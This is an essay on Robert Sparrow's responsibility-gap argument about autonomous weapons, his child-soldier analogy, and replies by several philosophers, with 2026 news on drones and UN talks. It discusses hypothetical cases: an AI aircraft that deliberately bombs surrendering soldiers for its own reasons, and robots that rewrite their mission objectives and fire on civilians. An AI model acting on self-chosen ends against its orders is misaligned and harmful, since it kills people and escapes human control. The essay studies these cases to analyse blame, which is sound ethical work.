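# Sparrow's child-soldier analogy and the responsibility gap for killer robots

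## Responsibility in war and the case of the surrendering soldiers

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. One of the most persistent objections to such weapons is that they could create what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which a machine picks a target and carries out an attack that would be a crime if a soldier had made it, but nobody can justly be held responsible. The best-known argument for this objection is in *Killer Robots* by Robert Sparrow (2007), a philosopher at Monash University in Australia. He argued that some future weapons would act too independently for us to blame their programmers or commanders, that blaming the machines would make no sense either, and that using them in war would therefore be unethical.

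Sparrow works from a single imagined case in which an uncrewed aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, bombs a column of enemy soldiers. They have laid down their weapons and made clear that they want to surrender, and they pose no threat to friendly troops or civilians. The AI makes no targeting error, its orders are clear, and it knows the situation and the likely consequences. It also has reasons. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, wants to frighten the enemy troops looking on, or is avenging other robots lost in battle. None of these reasons would justify the killing, and a human pilot who did the same would immediately be charged with a war crime.

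Whom should a court try? The candidates are the programmers, the officer who ordered the mission and the machine itself, and Sparrow finds serious trouble with all of them. (He goes on to compare such machines to child soldiers, who make their own decisions in battle but are too young to answer for them.)

Sparrow's argument depends on the details he stipulates. *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann 2023), a survey of the debate over lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), separates easy cases from hard ones. If an engineer deliberately programs a weapon to hunt civilians, or an operator sends it out to make an unlawful attack, the case is easy because a person used a tool to commit a crime. A case is hard when the weapon does harm although no human acted intentionally or carelessly. The argument requires the bombing of the surrendering soldiers to be a hard case. If investigators had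 found a software fault that proper testing would have caught, they could hold the programmer responsible for negligence, and there would be no responsibility gap.

### Cause, control and blame

Causal responsibility is just having brought something about. A storm can be responsible for a death in this sense without deserving blame for it. Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of blame or praise for an act. Sparrow is asking about moral and legal responsibility. The aircraft caused the deaths, and so, indirectly, did the officer who sent it, but that doesn't settle whether either is to blame.

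Most accounts of blame include a condition about control, which Kneer and Christen (2023) call the Control Principle in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*. They give the example of a driver whose wheel comes off. If she drove responsibly, had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the failure, she is blameless for the damage, even though she was driving. The idea is old in moral philosophy and central to Western criminal law, which discourages punishing people for unlucky accidents.

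In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias applied this principle to machines that learn, and coined the term "responsibility gap". As Kneer and Christen summarise the argument, a learning machine's behaviour changes over time and is hard to predict, so its designers, owners and users have only limited control over it. When it does harm, they may be blameless for the same reason as the driver. Blaming the machine also seems to make little sense, so there will be harms for which nobody can justly be held responsible. Matthias was writing about learning machines in general, and his argument applies to any machine that becomes hard to predict as it learns, whether or not it has desires.

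"Responsibility" is a loose word, though, and a gap in one kind of it need not be a gap in another. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci have distinguished four possible gaps, which Kneer and Christen set out:

- A culpability gap, where there is nobody whom we can justly blame or hold legally liable for a harm.
- A moral accountability gap, where the people involved cannot explain what an AI system did or why, because nobody can trace how it got there.
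- A public accountability gap, where citizens cannot get an explanation for a decision that a public agency made with such a system.
- An active responsibility gap, which looks forward: the people who design and use AI may lack the awareness, ability or motivation to meet their obligations regarding its behaviour.

Sparrow's gap is the culpability gap, and his case shows why it helps to distinguish it from other responsibility gaps, such as the accountability gap. Suppose technicians recover the aircraft's records and establish that it bombed the column because it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. The bombing is then fully explained, which closes the accountability gap, but the culpability gap remains because there is still nobody to put on trial.

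### Two senses of "autonomous"

How much of this applies to real weapons depends on what "autonomous" means, and Sparrow distinguishes two uses of the word. In the weaker use, a weapon is autonomous if it can act without immediate human control. Typically, this is a "fire and forget" weapon that can work out its own path or pursue its target to a limited extent after launch. He thinks such weapons raise no moral question that other modern long-range weapons do not. An artillery shell may also land in the wrong place, and whoever gives the order to fire accepts that risk.

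Some of the weapons Sparrow describes from 2007 did more than steer. Boeing's SLAM-ER cruise missile could choose a target once it reached its area of operations. The US Air Force was developing LOCAAS, a munition meant to search an area of 33 square miles, identify targets such as missile launchers and armour, and pick one of three warhead configurations for the attack. Sparrow still concludes that existing systems were analogous to long-range weapons that sometimes go awry. So a weapon can select and attack targets, which meets the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, and still fall outside his argument.

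Sparrow needs the stronger sense of "autonomous", in which a machine acts on reasons that depend on its own internal states. He calls these states its "desires", "beliefs" and "values", keeping the quotation marks. Because the machine forms and revises its beliefs and learns from experience, its behaviour is somewhat unpredictable, though not random. A fully autonomous agent also has ends that it has in some sense chosen for itself. On this view, autonomy and responsibility go together, so nobody else can be held responsible for an act to the extent that it stems from the agent's own ends.

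Sparrow's notion of autonomy is more demanding than Matthias's. A system that learns and surprises its makers would be enough for Matthias, but Sparrow denies that unpredictability by itself amounts to autonomy. He says he is agnostic about how autonomous existing or future weapons really are, and he doesn't claim that machines will become fully autonomous. He proposes to take the predictions of AI enthusiasts seriously and see what follows. Pointing out the limits of current hardware therefore doesn't refute his argument, but the argument also has little force against that hardware.

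### Why someone must answer for deaths in war

Even if nobody is to blame for the bombing, a ban on the weapon needs a further premise. People also die in floods without anyone being to blame. Sparrow takes the premise from *jus in bello*, the moral rules for conduct within a war. He holds that a just war can be fought only if someone can be held responsible for enemy deaths, and for civilian deaths in particular.

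The first reason he gives is respect. If war is to have any morality at all, the least we owe our enemies is that someone accepts responsibility for the decision to kill them or, failing that, can be held responsible for it. An army that does not meet this obligation treats its enemies "like vermin". The relatives of the dead are also entitled to know who was responsible for the killing and what that person's reasons were.

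Sparrow also argues that the rules of war must apply to someone. The principle of discrimination, for instance, requires combatants to distinguish legitimate targets from illegitimate ones, and this presupposes that we can say who is responsible for an attack that violates the principle. He therefore suggests that the requirement that someone be responsible may be a precondition of having rules of war at all, as well as one of the rules. If nobody can identify the people responsible for war crimes, nobody can prosecute them, and he expects this to have a disastrous effect on how armies fight.

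These reasons call for different things. The relatives want an explanation and a name. Prosecutors want someone whom a court can fairly convict. Respect for the enemy may require only that some person takes responsibility for the decision. A substitute for ordinary blame might therefore satisfy one of these reasons but not the others. Critics have also attacked the requirement as a whole. Sparrow applies it to every death in war, including lawful killings, so the atrocity in his example serves mainly to make the problem vivid. If the aircraft really chooses its own targets, the question of who is responsible arises for every soldier it kills.

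Sparrow accepts that it is sometimes very hard to determine who was responsible for a death in war, and that sometimes no one was. He regards these cases as regrettable but inevitable failures to live up to the principle, and they do not make the whole war unjust. He condemns weapons whose nature makes it *typically* impossible to hold individuals responsible for the casualties, so a single bombing that could not be traced to anyone would not be enough to condemn autonomous weapons.

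Sparrow uses anti-personnel landmines as an example of a weapon that fails this test. Critics have traditionally objected that mines do not distinguish soldiers from civilians. Sparrow adds that when an army uses mines, no one takes responsibility for deciding who gets killed. Whether a particular farmer dies is a matter of chance, and using mines implies that it does not matter.

The comparison with mines is helpful but not exact. We readily blame the officer who lays a minefield beside a village, so the missing responsibility must be for the choice of particular victims, and a critic could say that blaming the officer for laying the mines is enough. Also, nothing chooses a mine's victims, whereas Sparrow's aircraft chooses its victims and cannot be blamed for the choice.

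### Would human approval solve the problem?

An obvious remedy is to let the machine find targets and have a person approve each attack. When Sparrow raised the question with the program manager of the US Army's Future Combat Systems project, which aimed to have a "robot army" ready by 2012, the manager quickly insisted that humans would approve any decision to fire. Sparrow accepts that this avoids the problem in the short to medium term. He doubts that it will last, because the military pressures to build these weapons are also pressures to let them fire by themselves.

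Speed is one such pressure. As projectiles get faster and guidance improves, the time available to respond after contact with the enemy keeps shrinking, especially in air combat. Sparrow expects that it will eventually often be shorter than the time a human needs to make any decision, at which point a human operator would be a handicap.

Requiring human approval also makes a weapon depend on a working communication link with its overseer, which the enemy can jam and terrain or weather can break. The equipment behind the link is an obvious early target, and a successful strike on it could disable an entire robot force. A weapon that does not need the link survives longer and can operate further away.

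Competition between states strengthens both pressures. Once one state can field weapons that operate without human approval, weapons that require it are at a substantial disadvantage, and every other state has a powerful incentive to do the same.

Sparrow also doubts that human approval settles who is responsible, even while it is still required. He describes research into cockpit displays in which an AI interprets radar and other sensor data and shows the pilot moving icons, each marked as friend or foe and with a threat level. The pilot makes the final decision but relies on the machine for nearly all the information behind it. If the display is wrong, it is not clear that we can blame the pilot for the result.

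All of this is a forecast about incentives, which states can sometimes agree to resist. Nearly two decades later, we can check how accurate the forecast has been.

### Weapons and negotiations in late 2026

Discussions of autonomy in weapons commonly distinguish whether a human is in, on or out of the decision "loop." As Oimann explains the terms, a human is in the loop when an operator selects the targets and directly controls the attack, as with a remotely piloted drone. A human is on the loop when the machine performs these tasks and a supervisor can step in, as with Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets. A human is out of the loop when the weapon selects and attacks targets on its own. In one early report of this last kind, a UN panel of experts on Libya said that a drone called the Kargu-2 may have hunted down and attacked retreating soldiers with no data connection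 to an operator.

In Ukraine, the vulnerability of the communications link between drone and operator seems to be driving much of the move toward autonomy. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), an October article on a Ukrainian news site, describes the growing use of AI-guided drones in the war and explains why electronic jamming may be losing its effect on them. Мартищенко's Radio Svoboda report on Ukrainian forces, *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (roughly, "Found it, hit it, now without an operator"), quotes a description of software that can detect a target from a kilometre away when the human may not see it at all. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will displace human targeting completely, which is more or less what Sparrow predicted.

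Sparrow's case of the surrendering soldiers remains hypothetical. A September report from a Ukrainian news agency, УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), says AI helps drones and missiles navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming, but cannot yet fully replace the operator. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports activists' claims that drones able to strike independently have been used in select instances, though they have not been widely rolled out. Even these drones are autonomous only in the ordinary sense. Software that recognises a vehicle and keeps steering towards it after the signal drops is much closer to a fire-and-forget weapon than to a machine with ends of its own.

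The main forum for international rules has been the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations on autonomous weapons. ABC News reports that before the treaty's review conference in Geneva that November, seven countries including Brazil and Austria proposed negotiating rules that could prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The worry about blame was prominent enough that Stanciuc (2026) headlined a report on the outcome *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

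On 21 November, states at the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment that it would be binding. They chose that verb deliberately. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a treaty supporter's account of the last night (Løvold works with Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty). A clear majority had earlier backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. At around two in the morning the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both. Both were gone by half past three. Løvold also faults the United States for weakening the text.

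Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The convention decides by consensus, so any state that wants to remain free to develop these weapons can block a rule against them. Løvold concludes that governments serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere.

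## Why Sparrow finds no one to blame, and what child soldiers show

Sparrow's argument can be set out in five steps:

1. An army may use a weapon in a just war only if we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. We cannot justly hold the programmers of a fully autonomous weapon responsible for those deaths.
3. We cannot justly hold the commander who sends it into battle responsible for them.
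4. We cannot justly hold the weapon itself responsible.
5. So it is wrong to use fully autonomous weapons in war.

The word "justly" is important, because a court could always convict somebody. The conclusion also follows only if the list of candidates is complete. Sparrow considers three and does not discuss others, such as the government that bought the weapon.

Sparrow clears the programmer and the commander by appealing to his view of autonomy, on which an act that comes from an agent's own ends belongs to that agent alone. In an endnote he admits that this is an oversimplification, because people who helped the agent, or who are responsible for the circumstances in which it acted, may share some responsibility for the outcome. He still thinks that autonomous agents author their own actions, and that this blocks us from attributing those actions to anyone else. This concession is quite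 large, since an officer who launches an armed aircraft has helped to create the circumstances in which it acts.

### The programmer and the commander

Sparrow thinks it is fair to blame the people who built the weapon for an attack on surrendering soldiers, which they never designed it to make, only if they were negligent. They may not have been. If they warned the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, an army that uses it anyway takes on the responsibility. More importantly, the decisions of a system that learns may reflect its experience as much as its original programming, and at some point the programmers can neither predict nor control what it does. Blaming them would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

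The comparison with parents has a limit. We stop blaming parents partly because their grown children can be held responsible for their own actions. Unless the machine can also be held responsible, nobody takes over responsibility from the programmer.

The armed forces prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they would for a stray artillery shell. Sparrow agrees that this would work if autonomy were just a kind of unpredictability. But then a more autonomous weapon would be less reliable, and manufacturers advertise smart weapons as *more* reliable than dumb ones. He concludes that autonomy must instead be the capacity to choose targets. The commander's orders influence that choice without determining it, so he argues that it would be unfair to hold the commander responsible for the deaths that follow.

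This step is weaker than it looks. Sparrow needs the aircraft to be one that "could" attack the wrong target in a different sense from that in which a shell could go astray. He says this "could" must remain somewhat mysterious, because explaining it would require a theory of free will. Readers who doubt that a machine could ever have such a power will see only a weapon that sometimes fails, and they will blame the officer who risked using it.

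Three years later, in the interview *The Ethical Challenges of Military Robots*, Sparrow (2010) was clearer about which machines he had in mind. If a person operates a robot by remote control, that person does the killing. If a robot reacts automatically to its surroundings, we should think of it as a landmine, however sophisticated its computer, and hold responsible the people who placed it, ordered its use or designed it. (This fits poorly with his earlier complaint that no one takes responsibility for who gets killed when an army uses mines.) His argument applies only if we would say that the robot itself decided to kill, and he thought no military robot of the time was close to that.

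According to the interview, a robot also differs from a disobedient soldier because moral responsibility cannot pass to a machine that is unable to bear it. When troops commit a crime against orders, and their commander took all feasible steps to prevent it, much of the moral responsibility passes to them.

### Could we punish the machine?

Sparrow bases his case against blaming the machine on the claim that if someone is morally responsible for a crime, it must at least make sense to punish them. We may be unable to do so (the culprit may have escaped), but we must be able to imagine it.

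Sparrow considers how we might punish a future weapon. If it earned wages for its service and had projects of its own to spend them on, we could dock its pay for minor offences. For serious ones, we could lock it up, restrict it through its programming, send electric shocks through its damage sensors or destroy it. Sparrow denies that any of this would be punishment unless the machine suffered, though it might satisfy a desire for revenge.

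Not every internal state would count as suffering, either. If a victim's relative asks whether the machine has been punished enough, we can't reply that its gears are short of oil or that it has been unable to play chess online. As a test, Sparrow suggests imagining that we punish the machine and then discover that a different aircraft dropped the bomb. If the punishment was real, we should feel that we have seriously wronged the machine and owe it compensation.

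A machine that passed this test could be responsible for its crimes. However, it would also be a moral person, and we would have to care about its death as we do about a human soldier's. Such weapons were meant to let us fight without putting our own soldiers at risk, and this machine would defeat that purpose because it would itself be one of our soldiers. Sparrow believes that no machine will ever pass the test, though he does not try to prove it in *Killer Robots*.

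The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. If machines cannot suffer, and responsibility requires the capacity to suffer, then the machine is not responsible. The second half, that building machines that can suffer would defeat the purpose of using machines, only gives armies a reason not to build them. If an army built one anyway, the machine could be put on trial. Armies might well want to build one, since it could still react faster than a human pilot and fly without a radio link.

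### Why child soldiers?

By this point the machine seems too independent for anyone else to be blamed, but not developed enough to be blamed itself. Because this may sound contradictory, Sparrow looks for an existing case of the same kind. In the interview he calls child soldiers "the best model I could come up with".

A child with a rifle chooses whether and whom to shoot, and is far more autonomous than any robot that existed when Sparrow was writing. But young children do not understand the full moral significance of killing, so they cannot understand how a punishment is connected to their crime. Sparrow concludes that we should not punish them. Yet even their limited autonomy means that the adults who send them into battle do not control them. When child armies fought in Angola and Liberia, he writes, no one was in control, and no one was responsible for the civilian deaths.

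Sparrow says that the person who recruited the children seems to be responsible for recruiting them rather than for what they do in battle. Many critics reject this. For instance, Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, hold that the adults who arm children are responsible for the killings that result.

Sparrow adds an example to show that unpredictability isn't the problem. An army wants to kill a particular enemy and can either drop a bomb from a great height or send a child assassin. The child may well be the more reliable weapon, but the child might choose to kill someone else, which a bomb can't do. Better testing and higher accuracy therefore wouldn't remove the problem. Even if we knew that an autonomous aircraft would attack the right target 999 times in 1,000, Sparrow could still ask who was responsible for the one mistaken attack.

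### The grey area

Sparrow generalises from children to a "grey area" of agents that have internal states that function as goals. They are complex enough that we can no longer attribute their actions to whoever set them in motion, but they are not fully responsible either. Below the grey area are things with little or no autonomy, such as landmines. If anyone is responsible for a death caused by a landmine, it is a person who put it there. Above the grey area are full moral agents, who are responsible for what they do, whom we can fittingly punish, and who have moral claims on us. Both boundaries are fuzzy. In practice, he thinks, we tend to pretend that everyone falls above or below the grey area, which is not very convincing for children.

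Sparrow expects machines to enter the grey area and stay there. To enter, a machine needs to be complex, to learn and to pursue goals, all of which engineers are trying to achieve. To leave by becoming responsible for its own actions, it would have to be able to suffer in a way that moves us, and improving its tactical judgment brings it no closer to that. A machine could make extremely complicated battlefield decisions in a fraction of a second, with more expertise than any human, and still not be at all fit for punishment.

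The machine and the child differ in a way that Sparrow doesn't discuss. A child can suffer, and has as strong a moral claim on us as anyone, but lacks understanding. The aircraft in Sparrow's example knows what it is doing but can't suffer. So the two fall short of full responsibility for nearly opposite reasons. The child will also grow up. The analogy may show that an agent can make decisions without being fully answerable for them, but it doesn't show that this would be true of a machine that understood what it was doing.

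### Are child soldiers blameless?

The analogy also depends on what we think about real child soldiers. In *Child Soldiers* (2007), Jeff McMahan, a philosopher who works on the ethics of killing, begins with the case for thinking that they are not responsible at all. Armed men enter a village and threaten to kill an eight-year-old boy or his parents unless he kills his best friend in front of everyone. They take him to a camp, where they brutalise and indoctrinate him. A few years later they give him drugs to dull his conscience and send him out with an automatic weapon. It's hard to see how we could blame this boy, now 11 or 12, for fighting.

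But McMahan does not think that this settles the matter for child soldiers in general. Even badly abused children may be able to recognise that indiscriminate killing is wrong. When a neighbour's child torments the cat, we take a different view of it than when the dog does. And the category includes everyone under 18, though a 17-year-old differs very little from the 19-year-olds who serve in regular armies. His conclusion is that child soldiers generally have diminished responsibility, which varies from one to another. (He is mainly asking when it is permissible to attack them, but the point carries over to blame.)

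Sutherland (2023), in *The Spectrum of Liability to Defensive Harm*, reaches a similar view. She points out that many child soldiers are teenagers, and that in some conflicts more than half of them volunteered. In Britain, 22.1% of armed forces recruits in 2020 were under 18, and it would be strange to say that none of these young recruits is even partly responsible for what they do.

Some former child soldiers also hold themselves responsible. Thomason (2015), in *Guilt and Child Soldiers*, discusses Arn Chorn-Pond, whom the Khmer Rouge forced as a child to pull the clothes off prisoners before they were killed. He knows he would have died if he had refused, yet he describes himself as both a perpetrator and a victim. Thomason argues that this guilt is intelligible and even appropriate, because children who act out of fear may partly come to endorse what their captors want. It doesn't prove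 that anyone else may blame him, and she sets aside legal punishment. But his guilt is hard to reconcile with the idea that he was never a responsible agent at all.

The law may seem to be on Sparrow's side. Under Article 26 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, the court has no jurisdiction over anyone who was under 18 at the time of the alleged crime. However, this is a rule about whom one court may try, and it leaves open whether a 17-year-old can be guilty. Delegates disagreed widely about the age of criminal responsibility when they were drafting the statute. The Children's Caucus, which made recommendations on the draft, wanted the age set at 18 but was willing to treat the issue as one of jurisdiction instead. Fagan, Hirstein and Sifferd (2015), in *Child Soldiers, Executive Functions, and Culpability*, were still calling for a uniform minimum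 age long afterwards. (The court could not try Sparrow's aircraft either, since Article 25 limits its jurisdiction to natural persons.)

Sparrow says agents in the grey area are not *fully* responsible, which is compatible with diminished responsibility. But he also says that child soldiers "cannot be held responsible for their actions", and he needs something close to this second claim to conclude that no one is responsible for the deaths. Suppose a 16-year-old soldier shoots a prisoner and deserves some of the blame that an adult would deserve. There is a responsibility gap only if the adults who sent him do not deserve the rest. Sparrow would need to show that the adults' share of the blame shrinks faster than the child's share grows, and he does not argue for this.

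Real cases make Sparrow's analogy harder to support, because much of what excuses child soldiers is what adults have done to them. Thomason describes armed groups that kill parents in front of their children, rename the children and beat them for disobedience. In Sierra Leone, captors cut children's foreheads, packed the wounds with heroin and gunpowder, and stitched them shut. This treatment reduces the children's responsibility by increasing their captors' control, which is the opposite of what the analogy requires. A closer parallel to the aircraft would be a child excused only by immaturity, whom nobody has threatened or drugged.

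Another possible explanation of why using child soldiers is so obviously wrong is that it is a terrible thing to do to a child. McMahan thinks that soldiers should show child soldiers mercy, even at some additional risk to themselves, because these children have already been greatly wronged and have hardly had a chance at life. Nothing similar is true of a machine that cannot suffer. Sparrow acknowledges that the lack of a responsible person is neither the only nor the main thing wrong with using child soldiers. So we can't simply apply our horror at child armies to robot armies. We would first have to subtract the horror we feel at what is done to the children, and it is not clear how much would be left.

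### Does the machine really decide?

In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, Michael Robillard (2017) rejects the grey area, at least for weapons. He argues that a weapon either counts as a moral agent or does not. If it does not, the people who built and used it are responsible to the extent that they should have foreseen the harm and could have acted differently. If no one could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident, no more morally troubling than any other equipment failure. If the weapon is an agent, it is responsible in proportion to its autonomy. It may also have rights, in which case it could be seriously wrong to reprogram it, switch it off or make it fight our wars.

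Robillard thinks the weapon makes no decisions of its own. He compares it to an institution, describing it as a set of human decision procedures that runs on a computer but could in principle run in an office full of workers. He also worries that talk of a responsibility gap encourages designers and officers to stop asking whether they are at fault.

Sparrow would accept much of this for existing weapons, which he compares to artillery and landmines. The disagreement is about a future machine that really does choose. In his journal article *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, Robillard rejects the idea that something could make genuine decisions and not be responsible for them as incoherent. Children are an obvious problem for this view, since six-year-olds make genuine decisions but we don't hold them fully responsible. Robillard can reply that they are responsible to a small degree, but then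 he has accepted that some agents are only partly responsible, and he still has to say who bears the rest of the responsibility.

The philosopher Zac Cogley accepts that future weapons could make real decisions and argues that we could blame them for those decisions. In The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, he imagines a robot that cannot feel pain but has what he calls "machine guilt", an internal state that represents that the robot did wrong and how serious the wrong was, and causes it to revise how it evaluates similar actions. Other people's criticism can trigger this state. Cogley thinks such a robot would deserve blame because it can do wrong and acknowledge it, and blame serves to mark an act as wrong and get the wrongdoer to acknowledge that.

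He then argues that we could have reason to destroy or disable the robot in a way that expresses condemnation. He concedes that this may not strictly be punishment if it doesn't harm the robot, so he calls it "punishment*". But it could still deter, restore trust and teach the robot not to repeat what it did. Humans may need to feel painful guilt to learn from punishment, but the robot would not. Since the robot would feel no pain and have few aims of its own, an army could also in good conscience send it into battle in place of a soldier. If Cogley is right, a machine can be responsible for its actions even if we need not mourn its destruction as we would a soldier's death.

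Whether this works depends on what punishment is for. If the aim is to reform the offender, Cogley has a good case, and Sparrow allows that reform may not require suffering. Cogley's case is much weaker if punishment is meant to give wrongdoers what they deserve. He suggests that wanting to hurt the offender for its own sake is sadistic, but a retributivist can believe that a war criminal deserves to suffer without enjoying it. Cogley also admits that designers could skip the punishment and have the robot update itself as soon as someone tells it that it has done wrong. That sounds like fixing a bug, and the families of the dead soldiers seem unlikely to accept it as justice.

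People sometimes blame robots. In an experiment Cogley cites, a robot called Robovie refused to admit that participants had won a game, and 65% of them held it at least somewhat accountable. But the experimenters were secretly controlling Robovie, so the participants were blaming the wrong party.

### Two injustices

In the abstract of *Killer Robots*, Sparrow states flatly that no autonomous weapon can meet the requirement that someone be justly held responsible for the deaths it causes. At the end of the paper, he concludes more carefully that using such a weapon is unfair either to the people it kills or to the officer who ordered its use. An army can hold the officer responsible for the deaths, which would meet its obligation to the enemy but risks punishing the officer for something he or she could not control. If the army spares the officer, it wrongs the people killed.

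In the 2010 interview, Sparrow predicts that armed forces will eventually choose to blame the officer. He also says that if we use such weapons, we must insist on blaming the officer, which means imposing strict liability (legal liability for harm without proof of fault). The only alternative he offers is to reject the weapons and keep a human in the loop.

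## Can the commander be held responsible?

Several critics think that we can fairly blame the people who send such a weapon into battle, without resorting to strict liability. Simpson and Müller begin with the child soldiers. They agree with Sparrow that the grey area exists and that some killings fall into it. Their example is James Bulger, a British toddler whom two ten-year-old boys abducted and killed in 1993. If the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen it, they argue, no one was fully morally responsible for his death. (An English court took a different view and convicted both boys of murder.)

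Simpson and Müller deny that child soldiers leave the same gap. The Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), a rebel group that operated in northern Uganda and neighbouring countries, abducted children on a large scale and made them fight. In Simpson and Müller's view, responsibility for the people these children killed clearly lies with the group's leader, Joseph Kony, and the adult lieutenants who helped him arm and manipulate the children. Kony and these lieutenants put the children under extreme psychological pressure and led them into attacks that would probably end in unjust killings.

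The International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Kony's arrest in July 2005. In November 2025 its judges confirmed all 39 charges against him, for war crimes and crimes against humanity between 2002 and 2005. According to the American Society of International Law, 29 of the charges are for "indirect co-perpetration" or, alternatively, for ordering and inducing the crimes. Broadly, the prosecutors accuse him of committing those crimes through other people. But Kony is still at large, and the court cannot try him in his absence. It has convicted one of his brigade commanders, Dominic Ongwen, of 61 crimes and sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The LRA had abducted Ongwen as a child.

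Kony is an easy case because he wanted the killings. Simpson and Müller add a case in which the task itself is permissible. People have to learn to drive, but it is negligent to let a learner drive alone. If she hits someone, whoever let her drive is responsible, even if she could nearly drive. Simpson and Müller argue that the people who deploy nearly autonomous weapons are likewise responsible for any unjust killings, and that these people will usually include senior officers and politicians.

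### What if the machine passes its test?

The learner driver example shows that being nearly competent doesn't by itself create a responsibility gap. But someone in that example is responsible because they were negligent, and an army using killer robots might not be negligent.

Suppose an air force tests an autonomous aircraft for years and finds that it attacks the wrong people far less often than human pilots do. The air force sends it on a mission well within the conditions of those tests, and it bombs the surrendering soldiers. It is hard to say what anyone should have done differently. The responsibility gap may therefore return just when the machine becomes good enough to use, because an aircraft that passes its tests can't take over responsibility for its actions as a learner driver does when she passes hers.

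Simpson and Müller accept something like this for simpler machines, and argue that a death can be nobody's fault if the weapon was as reliable as morality requires. For Sparrow's machine, which can choose its own ends, they could instead say that deploying it is negligent however well it does in tests. Then someone would always be to blame, and Sparrow would be wrong about the commander. But if deploying such a machine is always negligent, armies should not deploy one, which is what Sparrow set out to show.

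### The soldier's share

Even when deploying the weapon is clearly wrong, blame for deploying it may not be the same as blame for the killing. An officer who leaves a loaded rifle in a playground is at fault before any child picks it up. In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman accepts that humans will obviously bear some responsibility for what armed robots do, and that Sparrow's question is narrower. When a human soldier kills a prisoner, part of the responsibility belongs to the person who made the final decision. Schieman calls this part the soldier's share, and asks who bears it when a machine makes that decision.

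Schieman answers that the humans do, because war is a collective act. Soldiers kill on behalf of a political community and under the direction of commanders. He says no soldier in war has ever met Sparrow's strict standard of autonomy.

Schieman supports this with the case of Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape and murder of a 14-year-old girl and killed her parents and six-year-old sister. The army had given Green a "moral waiver" to enlist despite his criminal record. At a mental health screening before the murders, he said four times that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and listed his interests as "None other than killing Iraqis". He had also told his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. The army eventually diagnosed him with antisocial personality disorder and discharged him. Schieman blames Green's superiors for letting him remain a soldier when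 he was plainly incapable of killing discriminately, and thinks that a machine with no moral understanding raises a similar concern.

I think this case helps Schieman less than he suggests, because he also says that Green's superiors would have been negligent even if Green had killed no one. If so, at least part of their blame is for how they supervised Green, which is separate from Green's guilt for the murders. If a machine had committed the murders, the superiors might be just as negligent, but nobody would bear the guilt that Green bears.

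Schieman argues that only moral agents can share responsibility, so a weapon without moral understanding is a sophisticated tool, and its users bear all of the responsibility for it. He compares such a weapon with Captor, a US Navy mine from the late 1970s that listened for Soviet submarines and launched a torpedo at them. Captor could misidentify a ship, but commanders chose where, when and in what political circumstances to lay it. He recommends treating more capable machines as the law treats teenagers, who may do some adult things but not others. The US Navy already does something similar with Aegis, its ship defence system, generally reserving the fully automatic mode for last-ditch defence against incoming threats.

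This is sensible advice for armies, but it doesn't remove the difference between careless and deliberate killing. A pilot who bombs soldiers he knows have surrendered is a murderer. An officer who carelessly launches an aircraft that does the same is guilty of something more like manslaughter. We blame careless people more when someone dies, so the officer can be blamed for the deaths, but less than the pilot. Schieman's response to Sparrow's worry about burdening commanders unfairly is "so much the worse for fairness". He argues that commanders have always carried a heavy burden and are uniquely able to ensure that their forces fight within the rules.

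### Command responsibility and learning machines

The doctrine of command responsibility already allows commanders to be punished for subordinates' crimes they did not order, if they knew or should have known about the crimes and could have prevented or punished them. The "should have known" test is often called the Yamashita standard, after a Japanese general executed for failing to stop his troops' atrocities in the Philippines during the Second World War. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions covers superiors who had information that should have alerted them to a breach and did not take all feasible measures against it.

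Roff argues in *Command Responsibility and Lethal Autonomous Robots* that this doctrine cannot cover machines that learn. She imagines an American assault in 2034 in which several robots rewrite their mission objectives and fire on civilians and friendly troops. She expects roboticists to say that the commanding officer is responsible, because somebody gave the robots permission to act. Roff replies that command responsibility requires knowledge and control, and the way these machines are programmed removes both. She concludes that legal responsibility for violations of *jus in bello* would disappear from the battlefield.

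Roff has a good point about knowledge. The commander may know that the aircraft will attack the wrong people sooner or later, but generals know the same about any large army in a long war, and we don't convict them merely for knowing it. Green's superiors had specific warnings about him, whereas a commander may have no such warning about a learning machine that has done well in every test.

Another obstacle is that command responsibility requires a crime to have occurred. Human Rights Watch lists this among the doctrine's elements, along with knowledge, effective control and a failure to prevent or punish. But a robot that cannot form a guilty intention may not be able to commit a crime, and Rethinking SLIC, a website on liability for international crimes, notes that this might rule out the commander's liability too. Prosecutors could still charge an officer who used the weapon to make an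 unlawful attack, but they would have to prove the officer's own guilt.

Strict liability would avoid all these problems, since the prosecution would not need to prove fault. Roff rejects it because it would "vitiate the entire doctrine of command responsibility". A commander who has taken every feasible measure currently has a defence, but under strict liability a court would convict her anyway, and the verdict would no longer distinguish her from a commander who ignored a massacre. Simpson and Müller point out that someone can be legally liable without being morally responsible. Strict liability might therefore be a good way to compensate victims' families, but it can't establish that the commander deserves blame.

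### How much control is enough?

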